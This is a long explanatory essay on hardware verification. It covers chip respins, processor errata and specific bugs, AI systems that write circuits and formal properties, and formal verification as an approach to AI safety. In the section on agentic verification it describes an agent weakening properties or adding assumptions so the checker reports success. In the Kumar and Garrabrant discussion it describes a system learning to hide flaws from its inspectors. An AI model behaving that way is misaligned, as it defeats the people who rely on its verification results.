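A respin can have causes that no property about RTL would catch. The most frequent causes in 2022, in order, were logic or functional flaws, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Property checking addresses logic or functional flaws, and apps for clock-domain crossings address some clocking problems.

First-silicon success also dipped in 2018, even though Siemens found that functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. The dip came from other problems, including signals that arrived too early or too late, voltage lost in the chip's power wiring, and circuits that mix analog and digital parts. Peter Clarke describes a similar pattern in 2024. Logic errors were still the leading cause of respins but were stable or declining, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing. So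 a project may prove more of its logic correct than its predecessor did and still need more respins.

Engineers report these causes themselves, and the categories are not always clear. Schirrmeister says the 2024 survey attributes 70% of respins to "design errors due to changes in the spec", but then explains that somebody misunderstood the specification. These are different problems. An independently written property might well have exposed a designer's misreading, but if the customer asks for a new feature after the first chips are made, every proof against the old specification may have been sound.

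The sponsor, Siemens, also has an interest in the results, because it sells verification tools, and it both writes the questions and analyses the answers. *Questa One SFV* (2025), a set of Siemens slides for its new formal product, concludes from the falling success rate that "investing more in traditional verification methods is a demonstrated failure". The survey doesn't show this. Foster was more careful, writing on the Siemens blog in September 2026 that the study doesn't establish that any individual factor causes lower first-silicon success.

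He favours the broader explanation that failures increasingly arise from interactions among hardware, firmware (the software a maker supplies to run the chip's basic functions), power management and security. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that even when a block is correct and its formal properties pass, the finished product can fail under real conditions. The explanation is plausible, but survey percentages can't do much to test it. Descriptions of individual bugs are better evidence.

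### How errata lists work

Processor makers publish such descriptions in errata lists. Intel defines errata as "design defects or errors" that may make a processor deviate from its published specifications (quoted in Yan 2024, *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing*). Makers issue corrected versions of a chip under the same product name, and Intel calls each version a stepping. Anyone designing hardware or software for a stepping has to assume that every chip of that stepping has all the errata listed for it.

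Errata lists usually grow after a chip goes on sale. AMD (2023) first published its errata guide for one family of processors in December 2022 and added 15 errata in May 2023. Smruti Sarangi (2007) found that almost every modern processor had tens or even hundreds of published design errors.

Researchers have long used these lists to study what verification misses. In *Microprocessor entomology*, Avizienis and He (1999) devised a classification of design faults and applied it to those found in Intel's Pentium II after its release. They concluded that the faults raised concerns about using such commercial processors in systems that must be highly reliable. Their study covered only one processor, and finding out whether makers keep repeating the same kinds of mistake required comparing many.

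### RemembERR

*RemembERR* (2022), by Flavien Solt, Patrick Jattke and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich, is a database of the errata that Intel published for the first twelve generations of its Core processors and AMD published for its processors from 2008. The errata lists are free-form PDF files, and the same bug often appears in several of them under slightly different titles. The researchers used a program to match similar titles and checked the matches by hand.

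| | Entries in the lists | Different errata | No workaround suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 | 35.9% |
| AMD | 506 | 385 | 28.1% |
| Both | 2,563 | 1,128 | About 33% |

They then recorded each erratum's triggers (the events that set off the bug), contexts (the operating modes in which it can happen) and effects (what goes wrong). Two researchers independently classified every erratum, using 60 categories. They agreed more than 80% of the time at first and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion, which took each of them about 30 hours.

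*RemembERR* reports that 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. A tester has to notice only one of a bug's effects, such as a wrong register value or a processor that hangs, but all the triggers must occur together, which makes these bugs hard to find by random testing. If each of two triggers occurs in one test in a thousand, and they are independent, both occur in only one test in a million. A model checker doesn't rely on chance to bring the triggers together, at least within a single block.

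But the most frequent triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling (slowing the processor to limit its power use), all of which involve much more than one block. Over two-thirds of the errata occur inside virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real processor) or require System Management Mode, in which firmware temporarily takes over from the operating system. To reproduce such a bug, a model checker may need the core, the power controller and some of the firmware in one model.

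Many bugs carry over into later chips, some across 11 generations. Intel's lists have 2.8 entries for each distinct erratum, compared with 1.3 for AMD's, although some of the repeats are within a single document. When a maker reuses RTL, it also copies any bugs in it, and equivalence checking can't reveal them. It can also make economic sense to leave a rare bug unfixed, because a correction might introduce another error and customers may already have software that avoids the old one.

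The share of bugs without a workaround differs from the share that makers never fixed. A maker may correct a bug in a later stepping without finding a workaround for the chips already sold, or may protect users with a workaround for years while still producing the faulty circuit. Software developers care most about the workaround, but someone judging the design process would want to know whether the maker changed the circuit.

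### A deleted value that comes back

Google published a program that reproduces AMD's erratum 1386. When an operating system switches from one program to another, it uses an instruction called XSAVES to store the first program's registers in memory, and loads them again when that program resumes. On affected processors, the following sequence goes wrong:

1. A program puts the word SECRET into a register called `ymm0` and gives up the processor. The operating system saves the registers.
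2. The program resumes and clears `ymm0`, so the word should be gone for good.
3. It runs UCOMISS, an instruction that compares two numbers, with an extremely small number as input.
4. Another program running on the same core causes a further switch. When the first program resumes, `ymm0` can contain SECRET again.

The second save apparently fails to record that the register is now empty, so the old copy in memory comes back. An ordinary program might continue calculating with that old value and have no way of detecting the error.

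The ISA correctly specifies what should happen here. An engineer who already had a formal version of the ISA could easily write a property requiring the saved copy to match the register. Proving it is harder, because the failure depends on a comparison instruction, the logic that saves registers and what the program did earlier. AMD has not explained why its verification missed the bug, but the interaction between parts of the processor seems the most likely reason.

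### A processor that fails after 1,044 days

Techzine's *Chip errata* reports that a timer bug crashes AMD's EPYC Rome server processors after about 1,044 days without a restart. At two billion clock ticks a second, that is roughly $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ ticks after a reset, which is further than any simulation or bounded search from the reset state gets.

An engineer can avoid the wait by letting the timer start at any value, a shortcut that Fadiheh and colleagues also used in their security proofs. The failure may then appear within a few ticks. But someone has to suspect the timer first, and then sort out any false alarms. So the erratum may reflect a search that was too shallow or a property that nobody wrote, and the published description doesn't show which.

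### A bug between two verification plans

Chipmakers rarely explain how a bug got past them. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) is an exception. It describes the performance bugs that the chip's designers found only after manufacture, including one in the branch target buffer, a table that a processor uses to predict where a program will jump next.

The hardware did not always sign-extend addresses correctly. Sign extension means filling the missing upper bits with copies of the top stored bit. If addresses have eight bits and the table stores only the lower six, 11110100 is stored as 110100. Copying the leading 1 into the two missing places restores 11110100, but filling them with zeros gives 00110100, a different address. The mistake is harmless for low addresses, whose upper bits are zeros. The operating system's core uses high addresses, which begin with a long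 run of ones, so AmpereOne often predicted incorrectly when running it.

The processor still computed every result correctly, only more slowly, so a proof against the ISA would pass. A separate property could have required the table to return the address it had stored. That property is short, covers a small piece of hardware, and would probably be easy to prove.

Nobody wrote it or any equivalent test. The engineers who checked correctness did not check the state of performance features when the processor switched security modes, and those who checked performance had no tests that switched modes. Each plan was reasonable for its own purpose, but neither covered the bug. Ampere's engineers then used the bug to improve their tests.

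### Why bugs escape

The cases in this section and earlier ones suggest five kinds of cause. Classifying the commercial chips sold since 2008, other than AmpereOne, involves some guesswork.

| Cause | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | A flag for very small results in the Core i7 | The specification had inherited the design's mistake |
| Missing property | AmpereOne's branch target buffer | Neither verification plan covered the case |
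| Search or proof too large | EPYC Rome's timer (possibly) | The failure lies about $10^{17}$ ticks after a reset |
| Interaction between blocks | AMD's erratum 1386 (probably) | The bug needs a comparison, a register save and a particular history |
| Firmware | The unprotected encryption key in HardFails | The RTL doesn't show where software will put the key |

Better solvers help directly with the third cause, and with the fourth where the blocks fit into one model. The others depend more on people, because faster search doesn't correct a wrong property or find violations of a property that nobody wrote. Spectre was also a case of a missing property, on a very large scale.

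Firmware failures are probably more common than errata lists suggest, since makers can often correct them with an update. The 2026 survey lists firmware among the contributors to respins. Darbari, who sells formal verification services, says in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that hardware teams are sometimes unaware of features that software adds, so nobody tests them. He also says his company often finds mishandled error cases within two or three weeks of joining a project. AmpereOne shows that a gap in awareness can easily arise even between two hardware teams.

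*RemembERR* classifies bugs by how they show themselves, not by why engineers missed them. A bug triggered by a change of power state might have been missed because a property was wrong or missing, or because a proof was unfinished. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors with language models, describes erratum ADL001 in Intel's twelfth-generation Core processors. Under rare conditions, the processor saves the wrong value for a pointer that belongs to an old set of arithmetic instructions. *ISAAC* attributes this and an AMD bug to subtle interactions of control logic, privilege modes and rarely used instructions. That explains why a test would seldom trigger them, but it doesn't show whether anyone had tried to prove the relevant logic correct.

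The wording of the lists often makes this impossible to determine. Software engineer Gabriele Svelto points out in *In the early days of personal computing CPU bugs were so rare* that phrases such as "complex microarchitectural conditions" hide the actual cause. Makers have understandable reasons to be vague, since a precise description could help attackers or show competitors how the processor works. Users sometimes find evidence of their own. Svelto describes Firefox crash reports in which an instruction that reads memory appears to have caused an error that only a write can cause, a sign that the processor has lost track of which instruction it was running.

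### Bugs that never appear on a list

An errata list contains only the bugs that the maker knows about and decides to publish. A company that tests its finished chips thoroughly, or has millions of demanding customers, will find more bugs and may end up with a longer list than a company with worse processors. Intel's 743 errata and AMD's 385 therefore don't show that AMD's designs were better. The two companies also sold different numbers of processors, with different features, and wrote their lists differently.

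The lists also don't show how many bugs a method prevented. If a proof exposes an error in a divider and the designer corrects it before manufacture, the bug never becomes an erratum. A block may have no errata because engineers proved it correct, because it was simple, or because nobody has found its bugs yet. Since Intel and AMD both used formal methods throughout the period that *RemembERR* covers, the database contains no group of similar processors designed without them.

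Evidence that formal verification prevents respins or errata has to come from inside the companies. Bentley could estimate what it had added on the Pentium 4 only because Intel had recorded how its engineers found each logic bug. Few chipmakers have published anything comparable.

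## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that write properties and circuits

Several bugs in the previous section escaped because nobody had written the right property. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to generate properties with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code. Others use AI to design the circuit and leave the specification to people. The risks differ because an equivalence checker can reject an AI-designed adder that adds wrongly, but no tool can check whether a specification matches what its author wanted.

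### Searching for a smaller adder

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), an early search of this kind, was done at the chip maker NVIDIA. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to look for better adders.

The slow part of addition is working out the carries. Let $g_i$ be 1 if position $i$ produces a carry by itself, and let $p_i$ be 1 if it passes on a carry from the right. Two neighbouring groups of positions, with the left one written first, combine into one group:

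$$(g, p) \circ (g', p') = (g \vee (p \wedge g'),\ p \wedge p').$$

With $x_i = (g_i, p_i)$, the carry out of position 3 is the first part of $x_3 \circ x_2 \circ x_1 \circ x_0$. The operation is associative, so the brackets can go anywhere. Evaluating $x_3 \circ (x_2 \circ (x_1 \circ x_0))$ takes three steps in a row, while $(x_3 \circ x_2) \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)$ takes two, because the circuit can compute both brackets at once. But an adder also needs the carries out of the lower positions, and producing all the carries takes four combining cells in the faster arrangement instead of three.

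A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer can include or omit a cell, which allows up to $2^{465}$ arrangements, about $10^{140}$. The NVIDIA program started from a known adder and added or removed one cell at a time. After each change, a fixed procedure restored any cells that the others needed, so every arrangement was a working adder. The program then ran a synthesis tool on the adder, and its reward was the reduction in area and delay. A search for 64-bit adders took about half a million changes and five days.

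At the same delay, the best 32-bit adders needed up to 16.0% less area than earlier designs, and the best 64-bit adders needed up to 30.2% less. Over much of the range of delays, though, the 32-bit adders saved only 2% to 8%. The researchers also tried some of the adders in a commercial tool that the program had not trained with. In the 32-bit comparison, these adders beat the tool's own at every speed except the highest.

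Roy and colleagues also trained a version on a simple formula for area and delay instead of real synthesis. It found adders that scored very well on the formula but lost their advantage after synthesis. The search could therefore exploit errors in the formula, but it could not produce an adder that gave wrong sums, because the rules for changing the circuit did not allow one.

### A rewrite of Google's arithmetic circuit

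AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has fewer restrictions. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The system received the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for AI calculations. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily, and the task was to reduce its area and power without changing what it did.

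AlphaEvolve found a way to rewrite a circuit to remove unnecessary bits. For instance, the sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 1,020, so it fits in 10 bits, and a 12-bit register would waste two. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the rewrite had gone into an upcoming TPU, and that such proposals must pass "robust verification methods". The announcement does not name these methods, but the old circuit could serve as the specification in an ordinary equivalence check. Google's chip designers validated the change. The improvement was modest, since synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same saving.

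Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. It quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the next generation of chips. The company doesn't describe the circuit or say how anyone checked it. A formal check is particularly valuable for a circuit like this, because a reviewer can't rely on familiarity to judge it.

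Software lacks the same safeguard. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports using AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that calculate with encrypted data. A programmer reviews the best version before merging it, because automatically checking that it is equivalent to the original is "currently an unsolved research problem".

### Four ways to score an assertion

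When the AI writes the specification, somebody has to decide what counts as a good one. Aditi (2026), in *EquivSVA*, gives a convenient example, a timer that counts down from 7. An input called `load` sets the count to 7, an input called `tick` lowers it by one unless it is already 0, and the output `expired` is 1 exactly when the count is 0. One of the reference properties is

`load |=> (remaining == 3'd7)`

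It means that the count is 7 at the next clock tick after a load. The example comes with three deliberately faulty timers, or mutants. One ignores `load`, one ignores `tick`, and one counts down without waiting for `tick`. Here is how four possible answers from a model would score against this reference property.

| Assertion | Valid syntax | Proved | Equivalent to the reference | Mutants caught |
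|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a load, the count is 7 at the next tick | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| The count is 7 at the same tick as the load | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |
| After a load, the count is at most 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| `expired` is 1 exactly when the count is 0 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |

The third assertion is proved but useless, because a three-bit count can never be more than 7. A vacuous assertion would also pass. The fourth is correct and useful, but it covers a different requirement from the reference, and none of these mutants changes how the timer computes `expired`. A proof alone therefore doesn't show that an assertion is useful, and a useful assertion may catch none of the mutants in a small set.

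### From FVEval to the models of 2026

*FVEval*, a 2024 benchmark from NVIDIA and Berkeley, tested models on 79 assertions that engineers had written for common blocks such as buffers and arbiters. Each model had to write the assertion from an English description. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. Its syntax was valid in 91% of cases, but a formal tool found its assertion equivalent to the engineer's in only 46%.

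*FVEval* also gives partial credit if one assertion implies the other, which raises GPT-4o's score to 58%. This credit can be too generous. In one task, every write to a buffer had to lead eventually to a read. GPT-4o answered

`wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`

`##[1:$]` means "after one or more clock ticks", with no upper limit. The engineer had used the keyword `strong`. Without it, SystemVerilog lets this check wait forever, so no design can violate the assertion. The assertion still received partial credit, because an assertion that is always true follows from any other.

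Some of the other mismatches come from ambiguous English. One description required an arbiter never to be "on hold or busy or on continued grant at the same time". The engineer meant that at most one of the three signals could be on at a time, but GPT-4o wrote a property that only forbade all three from being on at once.

In another part of the benchmark, the models saw only the RTL and had to write an assertion that a tool could prove. Given five attempts, GPT-4o succeeded on 90% of the state machines and 43% of the pipelines. One of its proved assertions states that a machine goes from state S2 to S0, S1 or S3. The assertion would still pass if the designer had swapped S0 and S1 in the RTL's rule for choosing among the three.

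These models are now more than two years old, and later work has improved on them in places. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, built a specialised system and compared it with general models on formulas of increasing depth. They counted an answer as correct only if it and the reference implied each other. On the three deeper levels, their system scored an average of 22.7 percentage points higher than the best general model, although the two were about equally good at syntax. This is solid progress on translating stated requirements, which is an easier task than finding the requirements in a long document.

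Aditi tested whether a model's answers depend on how the designer wrote the RTL. *EquivSVA* contains 120 behaviours like the timer's, each with four RTL versions that a tool has proved equivalent. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, received 96 designs covering 24 of the behaviours. It wrote 293 properties that used only input and output signals and that the tools could process, and 93 of these (32%) were provable. For 14 of the 24 behaviours, the number of provable properties differed between equivalent designs.

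Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a small model, so the 32% is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The variation between equivalent designs is the more interesting result. The data and scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the test on another model.

Newer benchmarks also put more weight on finding bugs. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, describe AssertLLM2, which has 83 real open-source designs with written specifications and both correct and faulty RTL. They caution that the set is still fairly small and that few other groups have used it. They also fault the older AssertionBench because its 100 designs lack English specifications and its reference assertions were derived from the RTL by other programs.

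### Agents that run a formal campaign

An agent is a system in which a language model calls tools, reads their output and chooses the next step. Zheng and colleagues describe several agents for formal verification. Saarthi writes a verification plan, turns it into assertions, runs a formal tool and uses the counterexamples to repair assertions that fail. It then adds assertions for uncovered parts of the design, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. ProofLoop attempts a narrower task, the RTL-only one from FVEval, with up to three rounds of feedback from a commercial prover. SuperSAGA needs a person to review its verification plan.

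*Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that finds RTL not covered by any property and writes properties for it. The workflow consistently raised coverage on both open-source and internal designs. The share of properties that the tool could prove depended mainly on the quality of the language model.

Coverage has the same weakness as proof, however. An agent can cover a line of RTL by restating that line as a property, which adds no information about what the line should do. Feedback from failed proofs can make this worse, because an agent with access to all the files can correct the circuit, weaken the property or add an assumption that excludes the counterexample, and the tool reports success in each case. Zheng and colleagues warn that when a system searches through many candidate assertions, selecting for success in the formal tool can favour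 weak or vacuous ones.

### From 219 words to a processor layout

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) describes another agent, which designed and tested two simple but complete processors with engineers guiding it, especially during debugging. Each processor took about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and one was put on an FPGA.

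Three months later, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the company Verkor, made the much stronger claim that the company's agent had turned a 219-word document into a complete RISC-V processor layout in 12 hours without human help. The document asked for the basic 32-bit instructions and multiplication, a five-stage pipeline and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. It also set a goal of 1.6 gigahertz, and the design reached 1.48. The processor scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard speed test, which the paper compares to an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so these figures come from design tools, not a manufactured chip.

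The agent checked its work by simulation and did not attempt a proof. It ran test programs on its RTL and compared each register write and memory access with Spike's. Spike is an existing software simulator for RISC-V. In one test, Spike's third write put a value in register `x2`, while the design wrote to `x5`. The agent traced the mismatch to a jump. The processor had already fetched the next instruction and should have discarded it, but executed it.

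Comparing the processor with Spike was a meaningful check, because other people had written Spike and the agent's errors could not affect it. But the comparison covers only what the test programs exercise, and Verkor names two of them, CoreMark and a program that computes checksums. Checking the ready-made properties of riscv-formal would have been an obvious next step. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", yet the requirements include neither interrupts nor privilege levels, both of which Linux needs. Verkor did all the testing itself, though it promised to publish the RTL.

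Krishna and colleagues found that the requirements had to be tight and measurable. When they left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly. With the limit in place, it added a cycle counter to its own tests and worked until it met the target. They conclude that such systems still need experienced architects to guide them.

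*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) gives people a larger role. A person set the goals for each stage, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution and approved the work. Agents wrote the RTL and verified it. The project's log lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and four runs on a real board. Running a design on a board can expose errors that a simulator misses, but it doesn't provide an independent specification of what the processor should do.

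### Use in industry

Siemens' 2026 survey included questions about AI for the first time. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants use AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

The survey defined AI broadly enough to include established machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the larger figure does not show how many teams use language models. The three leading uses are finding the cause of failures, generating tests, and modelling and analysing coverage. Writing formal properties is not among them. The main obstacles, which do not include cost, are fitting AI into existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results.

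### One model on both sides of the proof

Suppose an agent has to design the timer from the sentence "A load restarts the timer", and the model takes this to mean a timer that has already run out. It writes RTL that ignores `load` until the count reaches 0, and then this property:

`load && expired |=> (remaining == 3'd7)`

The proof succeeds. The property isn't vacuous, and it still catches a mutant that ignores `load` altogether. But the bug is serious if the timer is a watchdog, which restarts a computer unless the software reloads it in time. The software tries to reload the timer at 3, nothing happens, and a few ticks later the watchdog restarts a healthy computer. The only score that would reveal the problem is the comparison with a reference, and only if somebody else wrote the reference.

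When different people write the design and the properties, a mistake gets through verification only if both make it. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently misreads 5% of requirements. Both then misread the same requirement in 0.25% of cases, and the proof will usually still fail unless they misread it in the same way. If one model with the same error rate reads each requirement once and writes both the RTL and the property from that reading, all of its misreadings can get through, at least twenty times as many. In practice, people are never fully independent either, as the Core i7's underflow bug showed.

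Splitting the work between agents doesn't necessarily restore independence. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a system with one agent for verification and others for design and layout. If the agents use the same language model, they may well misread a sentence in the same way. Using a different model for the properties should help, but models trained on similar text may also share misreadings. The benchmarks described here don't measure this, because they score properties against designs that the tested model did not write.

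The problem also affects simulation. *AgentDV* (2026), which presents an agent that writes tests, notes that a test can pass because the reference model is wrong. Zheng and colleagues explain that properties written before the RTL are more independent of design errors, while those written afterwards fit the design's signals and timing better but may copy its bugs. Writing the watchdog's property first would prevent this copying, but if the same model later designed the circuit, it could still misread the sentence in the same way.

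For a processor, Spike or the Sail model can provide an independent interpretation of the requirements. A company's own watchdog has no such reference, so a person has to read the property, though that is much easier than reading the RTL. An engineer who knows what a watchdog is for may well ask why the property mentions `expired`.

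## Which advantages of hardware carry over to tasks for a restricted AI

By 2007 chip makers used formal verification widely, but programmers rarely used it outside a few safety-critical fields such as avionics. Harrison, who worked on Intel's Itanium proofs, gave three reasons for the difference.

Hardware is more modular than most software. Wires take up room and signals take time to cross a chip, so designers can't connect everything to everything else, and Harrison remarks that nobody can really design "spaghetti hardware". An engineer can therefore verify one block with a manageable list of assumptions about its neighbours. Tools can also automate more of the proofs, which saves time for people who know how to guide a theorem prover. A hardware error can also cost more than a software error, because the maker often can't patch the chip and may have to replace it.

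Harrison (2003) had already given the same list in *Formal Verification at Intel*, and added that the matter was urgent because the number of bugs in Intel's processor designs was growing fourfold with each generation.

The history since then suggests some more advantages. Much of the automation depends on circuits having a finite number of states. For arithmetic, instruction sets and synthesized netlists, people had already written exact specifications for other purposes. Hardware makers reused specifications across many products. Engineers could also check a property in simulation, so the property was useful even if the proof never finished.

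### Testing the list inside the chip industry

If these features explain why formal specification succeeded, it should be rare in chip work that lacks them. The table below is an inference from the cases in earlier sections and general knowledge of these fields, and nobody seems to have measured this pattern.

| | Analog circuits | Performance | Firmware | FPGA designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts with exact interfaces | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
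| Finite state that a tool can search | No | Yes | Often too large | Yes |
| Exact specification already written | Partly, as numerical limits | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Specification reused in later products | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Same properties work in simulation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Faults hard to repair after sale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Use of formal specifications | Rare | Rare | Rare | Fairly common |

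Expensive errors give engineers a reason to want proofs, but not a way to get them. The voltage in an analog amplifier can take any value within a range, so a tool can't list the amplifier's states. Engineers still rely on simulation for analog circuits, even though faults in them are as expensive as any others and were the second most frequent cause of respins in 2022.

Engineers have the same RTL and model checker for performance as for correctness. They can easily state that every request gets the bus within four cycles, but customers want typical programs to run fast, which has no exact definition.

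FPGA designs give the cleanest comparison, because they differ from other digital chips mainly in that engineers can reprogram them. In 2022 FPGA projects used formal property checking about 70% as often as projects for other chips. So the fear of a respin probably explains some of the use, but far from all of it. (FPGA teams may also be smaller, which would explain part of the gap.)

Firmware lacks several of hardware's advantages at once, so it doesn't help much in separating their effects. Centaur's microcode proofs are a useful exception because the engineers already had exact definitions of many microinstructions.

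On this evidence, an existing, exact specification and an automatic check matter most, and the other features mainly determine whether the work is worth paying for. But four cases are weak evidence, especially because the features tend to occur together.

### The case for AI without human models

A restricted AI would need formal specifications because it could not work out what people meant. To explain what its makers would gain in return, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. They must then decide whether to build what it proposes for the real city.

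Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system models people. They compare the system to a student, whose good exam mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past papers rather than the subject. Similarly, a system that has learned what people approve of may produce a plan that looks good but isn't.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all plans are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad plans, an approved plan is good with a probability of

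$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\%.$$

Inspectors may approve 80% of the bad plans if the system has learned to hide flaws where they don't look. The same calculation then gives 53%, so the inspection is nearly worthless.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers who reject a plan, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for plans that get past them. If every plan has a serious flaw and inspectors miss one flaw in ten, the chance that they approve at least one of 20 plans is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection less worrying because it happens only when people audit a design, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval all the time.

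Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns ordinary bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of a puzzle solver's objective, the solver would avoid solving puzzles, which is annoying but harmless. In 2019 OpenAI made this kind of error while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the reversed model quickly learned to write nothing else. It could fail in that way only because the ratings contained information about what people dislike. They add that a faulty system with a good model of people could manipulate them more easily.

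They also have doubts about their own proposal. A transit system serves people, so the task can hardly avoid facts about them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. Explicit specifications usually leave out something that people care about. It is also unclear how a superhuman theorem prover would lead to a better future for everyone.

Training data also matters. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in computer-generated worlds to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The language models that now write properties and RTL are not restricted AI by this standard. NVIDIA's adder search, which was trained only on circuits and their scores, comes much closer to meeting it.

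### How much an AI has to know about what people want

Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems. A system therefore needs a lot of information from people about what to do, and if it understands all that information, it has a model of them, perhaps an implicit one. Shah argues that a system without such a model won't be very useful, and people will turn to other techniques.

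The definition of a 32-bit adder fixes 33 output bits for each of $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs, about $6 \times 10^{20}$ bits in all. All of this is information about what somebody wants, but a single line of RTL supplies it, and the line contains nothing about why anyone would want to add. So a task can require very specific behaviour without requiring knowledge of people, as long as a short formal text determines that behaviour. Shah's objection still holds for tasks that have no such text.

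His point about competition is harder to answer. AlphaEvolve, which found a saving in Google's arithmetic circuit, uses general language models. If an equivalence checker can catch a wrong circuit whichever kind of AI designed it, a company has little commercial reason to choose a restricted AI.

Engineers who verify large systems have a separate reason to leave people out of a specification: complexity. If a specification covers $N$ concerns and any two of them may interact, a proof may have to deal with $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten concerns and 4,950 for a hundred. Human values would be among the most complicated subjects to specify.

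One remedy is to prove a short statement about the whole system and use statements about its complicated parts only as steps in the proof. Intel's proof of the multiply-add circuit needed exact statements about recoded digits and partial products, but the final result, $R = A \cdot B + C$, includes none of them. If one of these intermediate statements is wrong, either the proof fails or the mistake doesn't affect the result. Likewise, with a verified compiler, users of a verified program no longer have to trust anyone's description of the programming language.

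By analogy, an advanced AI could build whatever models of people it needed even if its top-level specification didn't mention people. This might make the specification easier to audit, but the AI would no longer be restricted, and inspectors would lose the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want. Somebody would also have to find a short statement that guarantees a good outcome for people without referring to them. School arithmetic provides such a statement for the multiply-add circuit, but nobody has found a comparable one for human welfare.

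### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal verification well beyond digital systems. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. For the arbiter in the section on the 1980s, the world model would be the transition system with the assumptions about requests, the specification would be mutual exclusion, and the verifier would be a model checker.

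Some of their examples are close to hardware practice. An AI could translate a program from C into Rust, with the old program as the specification. The translation would have to preserve the program's function and avoid certain classes of security hole. The world model would define the legal inputs and what an attacker can do. They also describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add proved facts to a library. Its training would cover mathematics and computer science, so it would know very little about the rest of the world. The agent would nearly be a restricted AI, although humans would still have written the mathematical texts it was trained on.

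Other examples are household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, all of which require a world model that includes people or living bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for each one. The Futurebus+ researchers did something similar when they let processors issue reads and writes at random.

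This works well for rules that must hold whatever people do, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. It doesn't help us judge whether a transit plan is good, because every plan fails if all the residents try to board the same train.

The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Chip designers can rely on proofs covering far longer runs because the digital model of a clocked circuit is extremely accurate.

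### Objections and a change of course

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers verified its software before it landed on Mars. According to an analysis he cites, computer and software failures account for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

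The prospects look much worse in biology. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is a DNA synthesis machine that won't make anything harmful. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to cause harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even with a proof, a buyer would find it hard to confirm that their machine is the one the proof describes.

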